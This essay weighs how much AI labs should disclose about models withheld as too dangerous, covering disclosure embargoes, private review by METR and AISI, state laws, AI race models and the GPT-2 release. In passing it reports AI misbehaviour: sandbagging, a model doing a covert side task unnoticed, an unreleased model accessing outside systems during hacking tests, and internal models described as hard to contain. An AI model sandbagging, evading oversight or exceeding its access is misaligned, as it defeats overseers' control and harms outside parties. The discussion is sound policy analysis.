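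There is a good case for publishing the details of software vulnerabilities. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it does less additional harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a researcher's discovery, published in 2003, of how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint is worse still, since it helps a country build a nuclear bomb without helping anyone defend against one. Many misuses of AI are more like the lock problem than a software flaw. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice,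 which a software update can't fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Several researchers who had published text generators disagreed. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a fake-news generator called Grover, thought malicious groups could easily build their own and defenders needed to study the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that security embargoes often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several.

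Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the people to worry about most are moderately skilled attackers, who could apply a technique but would never have thought of it. Publication makes the most difference to them, because a state intelligence service may be able to rediscover the technique and a complete novice can't use it even with instructions. This seems right, and it gives a lab more reason to delay publishing a set of working prompts, which could help these attackers a lot, than a percentage score, which would help them little.

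Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion does not settle what a lab should publish about a withheld model. The disputes they discussed were largely about releasing models and code, which help a misuser far more than a test report does. They mention that openness also helps outsiders hold a lab to account, but they deliberately weighed only its effects on security. The need for that accountability is much of the case for publishing when a lab withholds a model.

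The comparison with software also works much better for some abilities than for others. When a model is good at hacking, much of the evidence consists of individual flaws, each with an owner and a possible patch, and the usual disclosure rules fit these fairly well. They don't fit the method used to elicit the ability, because a good method still works after maintainers have patched every flaw it helped to find. Someone can use it on another model to look for new ones. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI safety researchers, notes that methods for eliciting dangerous abilities may be sensitive even where the results are not.

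### What could take the place of a patch

A lab could publish the details once it has better safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 says the company will make models of Mythos Preview's class generally available once it has developed far stronger safeguards, but gives no date. A general release would let outsiders test many of the lab's claims, but the safeguards would stop them from testing claims about the most dangerous abilities unless the lab lifted some restrictions for approved researchers.

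The lab could instead wait until defenders have prepared. For software, this can at least be measured. Anthropic promised that once patches were "widely deployed" it would give much more detail about what Mythos Preview had found, but it didn't define "widely". A lab could name a figure, such as patches for 80% of the serious flaws it had reported, and publish its progress every month.

Babbush and Neven faced a similar problem outside AI. Their group at Google had designed quantum circuits, the programs of a quantum computer, that could break the cryptography protecting most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical hardware in earlier estimates. No existing machine can run them. Google published the size of the circuits and a cryptographic proof that they exist, but withheld the circuits. The remedy is to move to cryptography that resists quantum computers, and Google has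 set 2029 as the target for its own move. Publishing the circuits would be much less dangerous once everyone had moved, but Babbush and Neven did not commit to a date for doing so.

Defenders may never be ready for some biological threats. Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still no vaccine against HIV. A lab that waited for a defence against every pathogen its model has information about could wait forever.

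The remaining candidate for when to publish the details is the arrival of public models with the same ability. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai published the model's hacking scores immediately but delayed the download by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the model. Two weeks is very short, about the average time maintainers took to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's figures.

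Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, its 135-day embargo would have ended on 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3 became available. An embargo designed for single flaws happened to last almost as long as Anthropic's lead over open-weight models in building exploits. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that progress in these models was making the dispute irrelevant.

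Shevlane and Dafoe would object to a lab that published because someone else was about to. They think researchers should ignore that excuse and ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise the least careful group decides for everyone. The objection has less force once the other model is public, because the lab is no longer predicting what someone else will do. But even if the two models score similarly, the withheld details could still be harmful, because they might include a better elicitation method that would make the public model more dangerous too. The lab can check this by trying its method on the best public model. If the model's scores on dangerous abilities don't rise, there is little reason left to withhold the method.

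### Setting a date

If a lab commits to publishing the details after a particular event, the event may never happen, and the lab can argue about whether it has. A calendar date is much harder to dispute, but it may arrive while the details are still dangerous. It therefore makes sense to use both, with a different rule for each kind of material. The table lists some suggested rules, of which only the one for individual software flaws is established practice.

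| Withheld material | What would make it less harmful | When to publish | If that never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a software flaw | A patch that users have installed | Up to 30 days after the patch | Publish at the deadline anyway |
| Records of the model's hacking tests | Patches for the flaws they reveal | When the details of those flaws are public | Publish with the unpatched flaws blacked out |
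| Elicitation methods | Public models that do as well without them | When the method no longer improves the best public model | Public review every six months |
| Answers about making pathogens | Reliable treatments, vaccines or controls on materials | When outside biosecurity experts agree | Public review every year, perhaps without ever publishing |

At a public review, the lab would either publish the material or state what it was still withholding, why, and when it would next decide. Security researchers already make similar allowances for hard cases. CERT/CC gives companies more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard, and Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

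A review is weaker than a deadline for publication, because a lab can keep finding reasons to wait. This may not matter much for elicitation methods, since newer models tend to need less help to reach the same score, which makes the old methods less valuable. But answers about pathogens could stay dangerous for decades. A promise to publish them someday is of almost no use to a sceptic who wants to know whether they are correct. The sceptic would need someone qualified to look at them now.

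## The case for showing the evidence to reviewers instead of the public

Supporters of private review would have the lab show all its evidence to a few cleared experts as soon as it announces its decision, and have those experts tell the public what they concluded. A sceptic could then find out whether a withheld model's answers about pathogens are correct without reading them.

Most readers couldn't check the raw evidence. Legislators and most AI researchers can't tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible. Publishing the evidence would inform some virologists and anyone planning an attack, but everyone else would still have to rely on the virologists' judgment. Investors similarly rely on an auditor's short opinion instead of reading a company's books.

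Reviewers can also examine material too dangerous to publish, including the prompts, the complete transcripts and the model itself. They can do this within weeks, and a lab that had exaggerated the model's dangers would struggle to fake their verdict.

### A statement in place of the evidence

McCaslin and colleagues built private review into their STREAM standard. The lab decides which details are hazardous. STREAM flags some likely ones, such as ways around a model's safeguards, but a lab can treat any detail as hazardous if it reasonably believes publishing it would be against the public interest.

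The lab then leaves those details out and publishes the rest. One of STREAM's sample passages has about 600 words of laboratory steps blacked out.

Next, the lab gives the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which writes an attestation about them. The lab publishes the attestation in its report and confirms that it handed over those particular details. A lab that does all this loses no marks for the omission. Saying only that an outside group had "reviewed the model" wouldn't be enough, because readers couldn't tell whether the group had seen the hazardous part.

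The reviewers' attestation is more useful if it describes the review in detail. Suppose a lab says its model can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. The reviewers could name the version they tested and say how long they had it. They might report that three virologists marked 60 of the 200 answers, without knowing which came from the model and which from human experts, and give the number judged correct. They could also list what they asked for and didn't get, and say whether the lab had changed their statement. None of this would help anyone grow a virus. A statement that the reviewers "found the lab's concerns credible" would be just as safe to publish, but a sceptic would learn very little from it.

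### What reviewers need to see

The access reviewers get limits how reliable their verdict can be. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels of access, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each level would let reviewers check when a lab claims its model is dangerous.

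| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question it, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | The lab's statements about its own tests; broad topics in the training data | At least 20 working days | Whether the model can do the task at all |
| 2 | Also retrain it on chosen data, change its sampling settings, see the probabilities behind its words | Also a detailed account of the lab's test methods | At least 20 working days | How reliably it does the task, and with how much help |
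| 3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Whether the lab's own results are right, and whether the model had seen the questions |

The paper suggests the third level of access for cases where a release decision depends on the test results, which describes most decisions to withhold a model. But much of the argument for deep access is that it helps evaluators find dangers that ordinary questioning misses. Retraining can bring out an ability the model didn't show, and examining its internal workings may reveal that it was underperforming on purpose. A lab that claims its model is dangerous has already found the danger, and reviewers with first-level access can confirm it if they watch the model break into a test network by itself.

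Reviewers are more likely to be misled about how the lab got its results, so they need third-level information. Full transcripts show whether a person steered the model at the difficult moments and how many failures the lab left out. If the lab also lets reviewers search the training data, reviewers can check whether the model had already seen the test questions. The paper expects labs to mix levels, so a lab could reasonably give reviewers simple access to the model and complete access to the records.

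Opening the records creates a security risk, since transcripts may describe pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. The paper proposes precautions that other industries already use, such as reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, and logs of who opened which file. These suit the review of a withheld model fairly well, because a virologist, for example, can grade answers in a locked room and take only the grades out.

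The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but labs have often given evaluators much less time. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Launch dates are part of the reason. A lab that has decided to withhold a model has no launch date to meet, so it has little excuse for hurrying its reviewers.

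### What outside reviewers have done

The most detailed public record of private review comes from the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk, for instance of sabotaging the company's own work. A lab that withholds a model argues the opposite, but in both cases the reviewers have to vouch for evidence the public can't see.

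METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the first attempt at such a review. Anthropic gave METR the complete report, an internal team's criticism of it, and samples of test data. METR interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on, and the answers remain secret.

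METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of one redacted passage, about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

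In the second round, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the public version had five redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), only one of them protected public safety, and the other four protected commercial secrets. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, but that the public would have learned little more about the risk from any of the five. Sometimes a lab hides even the subject of what it has removed. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "Appendix redacted".

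Private review also revealed an overstated danger. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report, and Anthropic acknowledged in reply that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR included this in its public review. If a lab had withheld a model because of that result, outsiders could not have discovered the problem themselves.

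METR made some of its other findings just by reading carefully. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff members thought Opus 4.6 could soon be made to replace an entry-level researcher. But the public system card showed that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's (2026) review of the February risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

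Because Opus 4.6 was public, METR could agree with a conclusion that Anthropic hadn't supported. METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had reported it automating research in an important field. In the sabotage review, too, METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a withheld model don't have this outside evidence, so they depend much more on what the lab shows them.

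METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the section nor METR's review of it applied to Mythos Preview. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

A newer internal model has had less outside scrutiny. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered "Model 2", which it uses heavily but doesn't plan to sell. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so it isn't claiming that the model is too dangerous to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But outsiders can't test this model either. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi described it as probably the best model in the world and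 was pleased by how much the company had disclosed, provided it hadn't silently left out the worst. An outside reviewer with the full report could have checked whether it had.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, to request such a review and approve the reviewers. The Trust didn't request one for the August report, as thezvi noted. When Anthropic rewrote the policy earlier that year, it required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and the company itself judged the report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Keeping a powerful model inside the company doesn't meet that test by itself, though that is when outsiders most need a reviewer.

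### Reviewers who run their own tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, mostly tests models itself. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

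The institute also published reasons to discount this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show how the models would do against a company with an alert security team. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking.

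AISI, a government body, confirmed a lab's claim of danger and published the success rate, cost and main weaknesses of its own test, which is close to what supporters of private review want for a withheld model. Someone planning an attack learns from these figures that a break-in is possible and cheap, but not how to carry one out. AISI had already done something similar for a model the public couldn't use when it reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

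Private firms publish results of this kind too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the success rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol by difficulty. On one set of tasks, using real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any of the hardest ones. A lab trying to persuade people that its model is dangerous might leave out that last result, which is a good reason to have someone else write the report.

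### What the law requires, and what labs can black out

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require an independent reviewer to read that text.

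Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available for others to use. This requirement covers limited releases to chosen customers, but not models that stay inside the company. Large developers also send the state summaries of internal risk, which are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may learn about a dangerous internal model from these summaries, but they have no duty to tell the public whether they find the evidence convincing.

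New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A lab that sells other models would have to publish a framework even while withholding its best model. But a framework describes the company's general procedures, so readers wouldn't learn from it how the withheld model had scored.

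Illinois has gone further towards private review with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit of a company could cover a model it never releases, whereas a report tied to a launch can't. But auditors can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without judging whether a particular model is as dangerous as the company says.

The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators the most access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* interprets the code to mean that they should get the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards and, where the risk and the test warrant it, its training data and past results. The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model and may redact it only where national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary.

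These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The recitals of the EU's AI Act exclude a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. If a lab's secret model writes much of the code for the models it sells, lawyers could disagree about whether that exclusion covers it.

The US federal government has its own arrangement, and the public knows very little about it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October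 called the result a licensing system in practice.

The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may be examining models carefully, but a sceptic can't give any weight to a review whose methods and conclusions are secret. The framework's 30 days also run up to a release, so they have no obvious starting point for a model that a lab never intends to release.

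### Whether the reviewers can be trusted

Critics of private review object first that the lab controls access. It usually chooses the reviewers, decides what they see, and can decline to invite them back. Sometimes the reviewers also have to trust the lab on important points. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* mentions a case in which METR got only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. OpenAI was vouching for METR's findings, although outside review is meant to check the lab's own claims.

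METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that reviewers who depend on a lab aren't always timid. But readers see only published reviews, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. A nondisclosure agreement also let the company check the text for sensitive information before publication. METR reworded one minor point as a result and disclosed the change. It wants future agreements to let the lab redact text but not veto the review.

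Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This protection is easy to provide and rather effective, because if the public knows in February that a review has started and nothing has appeared by June, people will ask why. A lab that withholds a model could name its reviewers on the day of the announcement and let them say at any time that they had withdrawn or that the lab had refused them something important.

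Reviewers can also all make the same mistake. They may use the lab's own answer key, test the same version of the model, or share an assumption about what a novice would find difficult. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader gives the lab's claim a 20% chance of being true, and each reviewer confirms a true claim 90% of the time. If the claim is false, there is a 5% chance that a shared error leads every reviewer to confirm it. Without a shared error, each reviewer has a separate 10% chance of confirming the false claim.

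One reviewer's confirmation raises the reader's confidence to about 61%, and three confirmations raise it to about 78%. Without the shared error, three would raise it to more than 99%. Adding reviewers of the same kind therefore helps much less than it seems to. It would be better for one group to mark the lab's answers, another to write its own questions, and a third to look for human help in the transcripts.

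Many of the people qualified to test for dangerous abilities took up the work because they were already worried about AI. They will look hard for problems when a lab says its model is safe, but they may be less inclined to look for flaws in a claim that a model is dangerous. At least one reviewer should therefore be someone who has publicly doubted such claims of danger.

Private review also spreads the hazardous material to more people and computers. In October 2026, AISI described how it had tightened the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. It has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own hacking tests. A government institute with specialist staff can probably manage this risk better than most reviewers. This is a reason to keep the number of reviewers small, even though a larger and more varied group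 would be more convincing.

If trusted experts publicly confirm that a model can do something dangerous, people who want to do harm learn that the lab wasn't exaggerating, even if none of the evidence leaks from the review.

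## The case for saying little

A lab that redacts its evidence, delays publishing it or has it reviewed privately protects the details of a dangerous ability, but the public still learns that the ability exists. People who want labs to say little think this knowledge causes much of the harm. In their view, a lab should withhold the model without explaining why in public, publish only what the law requires, and warn governments and defenders privately.

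News that an ability exists changes how much it is worth spending to get it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival lab could spend $500 million trying to build a model that breaks into well-defended networks, and that success would be worth $2 billion. If the rival thinks it has a 10% chance, the attempt is worth $200 million on average, so it doesn't try. Then another lab announces such a model. The rival raises its estimate to 60%, which makes the attempt worth $1.2 billion, and it goes ahead even though it has learned nothing about the method. Criminals deciding whether to spend months trying to get the same ability out of a public model would reason similarly. Redacting details doesn't reduce this attention hazard, because the announcement alone creates it.

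A lab that says nothing also gets none of the publicity that an announcement of danger brings, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate.

### How news of a rival's progress affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave a mathematical argument for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

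A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when there are two teams.

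| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

AI labs have a fair idea of their own capability, so the last two columns matter most here. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader reduces its safety precautions if the runner-up is close. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams have little reason to take risks, and a weak team that takes them wins only if its rivals are also weak.

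Openness is safer in the fourth row, where enmity is low and capability varies little. A team that doesn't much mind losing gives up once it sees that it is behind, so the leader can be careful. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such cases, and keeping it secret when enmity or the importance of capability is higher.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead improves the odds of winning. By their formula, a team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 20.

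In one model of competition between states, those that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. Openness reduces the risk when decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in capability determines who wins, is low or moderate, because the first effect is stronger. It can increase the risk when decisiveness is high. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, openness began to increase the risk at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time.

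Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and felt little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race.

Secrecy had the opposite effect with long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, declared that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race if it had credibly shared what it had. They chose these cases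 to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. Still, the missile race suggests that making an alarming claim without evidence can be worse than saying nothing or proving the claim.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive in its final stages, in well-established fields, and where people believe progress will be fast. That describes AI better now than it did in 2023, when they gave language models as an example of possible hype. If the leading labs are also close in capability, this favours silence.

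*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about rivals. It reports that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. A lab that announces a big lead could well make its rivals less careful, although people playing a simplified game may not behave like companies with billions of dollars at stake.

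### When hiding progress makes a race worse

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion because the two firms in their model can react to each other. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race, or they may keep to a safe pace because each knows the other will start racing if it sees cheating.

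This threat works less well if firms can hide models until they release them. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development and firms reveal their models a year after building them. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Over part of the intermediate range of risk, firms stop cooperating if the delay is too long. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace no matter how long the delay is.

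In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't make agreements, so secrecy is better advice for labs that have no hope of cooperating than for labs that might. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for labs to slow down together, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Labs that intend to do this need to know what their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track progress inside each company. The evaluator could probably report to the other labs without telling the public about every dangerous ability.

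### What readers conclude from silence

Economists have a strong argument against staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Even a monopolist therefore does best to tell the whole truth.

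Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that when a salesman can withhold facts but not misreport them, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable. If a lab announces that its model is too dangerous to release without showing any evidence, readers who reason this way will decide that it has none.

The argument works only if readers know that the seller has the information and notice when the seller withholds it. Readers must also be able to easily check what the seller says, and the seller must lose nothing by saying it. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A lab's claim, without evidence, that a model is too dangerous to release is more like the doctor's claim.

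The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains that a manager in Verrecchia's model publishes news above a certain quality and withholds the rest. In the apple example, suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 100, and proving the number costs the seller the value of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples now stay silent, because buyers expect a silent seller's box to hold 10 on average, and a seller who proved that it held 20 would also be left with 10 after paying the cost. If proof costs 50 apples, almost nobody offers it, and buyers should assume that a silent seller has an ordinary box.

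One drawback for a lab of publishing its evidence is that it would help people who want to misuse AI. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every manager the same amount, but this drawback probably grows with the danger. A lab may therefore stay silent because it has no evidence or because it has evidence of grave danger. Readers can't easily tell which, and a lab can also cite public safety when it really wants to protect a trade secret.

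Cost is a poor reason to withhold harmless details, such as the number of questions in a test. Before a lab announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it could argue that publishing even these details would draw attention to the ability. The announcement itself draws most of that attention, so readers have good reason to be suspicious if the lab still withholds the details afterwards. The case for saying little is therefore much stronger for a lab that hasn't announced anything.

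### Unreleased models inside the labs

A lab can easily stay silent about a model that outsiders don't know exists. Readers can't draw conclusions from the missing evidence, and rivals don't hear news that would make them hurry. But a company that cancels an announced launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has to say something.

Such a secret is hard to keep. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources told Mills, a reporter at Axios, about the far stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep internal. They said rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

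Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security work. Two dozen sources are good evidence that many insiders are worried, but their accounts don't let outsiders measure how dangerous the models are. Rivals and attackers learned from the report that much stronger models exist, while sceptics got no test results to examine.

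The companies have published some information about unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and restored limited access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal hacking tests, and that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

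Besides its August risk report on "Model 2", Anthropic has publicised an unreleased model's successes in mathematics. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that a research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. When the full proof followed in November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge shared millions of lines of computer-checkable code with it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

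Rivals can learn a good deal from results like these about how strong a lab's unreleased models are. A lab that publicises them can't convincingly claim to be keeping quiet about the same model's dangers to avoid speeding up a race. It might still have a good reason not to mention a particular ability in biology or hacking, because a mathematical proof doesn't reveal such abilities.

Grossman's reasoning applies again once people know that a lab has a strong internal model, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. When a lab announces that a model is dangerous, it wants to be believed, so missing evidence suggests that the danger is small. But a lab that uses a model every day wants people to think it is safe, so readers should suspect that any unpublished safety results are bad.

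### Warning defenders without telling the public

The chief objection to saying little is that silence hides internal use, which can hurt people outside the lab. OpenAI's unreleased model reached other people's systems while the company was testing it. Mills also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Silence also gives defenders less time to prepare. If one lab has a model that can break into hospital networks, another lab or a government may have one within months, and hospitals that weren't warned will have lost time to fix their systems.

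Supporters of silence reply that a lab can warn the people who need to act without telling everyone else. Software companies already receive reports of flaws in confidence. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with its teams. A lab could share its evidence with a group like this and give governments the test results and access to the model.

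Private warnings work best when a few organisations can do most of the defending. The makers of the main web browsers, for example, could patch them for billions of users after a private warning. But a warning that attackers will soon be able to get into ordinary company networks is useful only if it reaches thousands of companies, and nobody can keep a secret among that many. Recipients also have to believe a private warning, so the lab must still show its evidence to someone.

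Private warnings don't improve public oversight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and hinder robust public debate about the risks. If only a lab and a few officials know about a dangerous model, voters can't object to how the lab uses it, and the officials may want its abilities for themselves.

A government could reduce this problem by publishing the number of confidential warnings it receives each year, without naming the labs or the abilities. But so few labs can build the strongest models that even a count of one would lead people to guess which lab sent the warning.

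## What was published about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, and whether it held up

People who disagree about how much a lab should publish partly disagree about facts. They differ on whether partial evidence convinces sceptics and later proves accurate, whether published detail helps people who want to cause harm, and whether something else, such as a reviewer's verdict, can replace that detail. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview are the best available test of partial evidence, because in both cases the lab published some of what it knew and withheld the rest, and outsiders later learned enough to check the lab's claims against the model.

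### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper on how it built the model, scores that beat earlier systems on seven of eight standard language tests, and a selection of the model's writing. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI disclosed that this was the best of ten attempts, and that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. OpenAI also released a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

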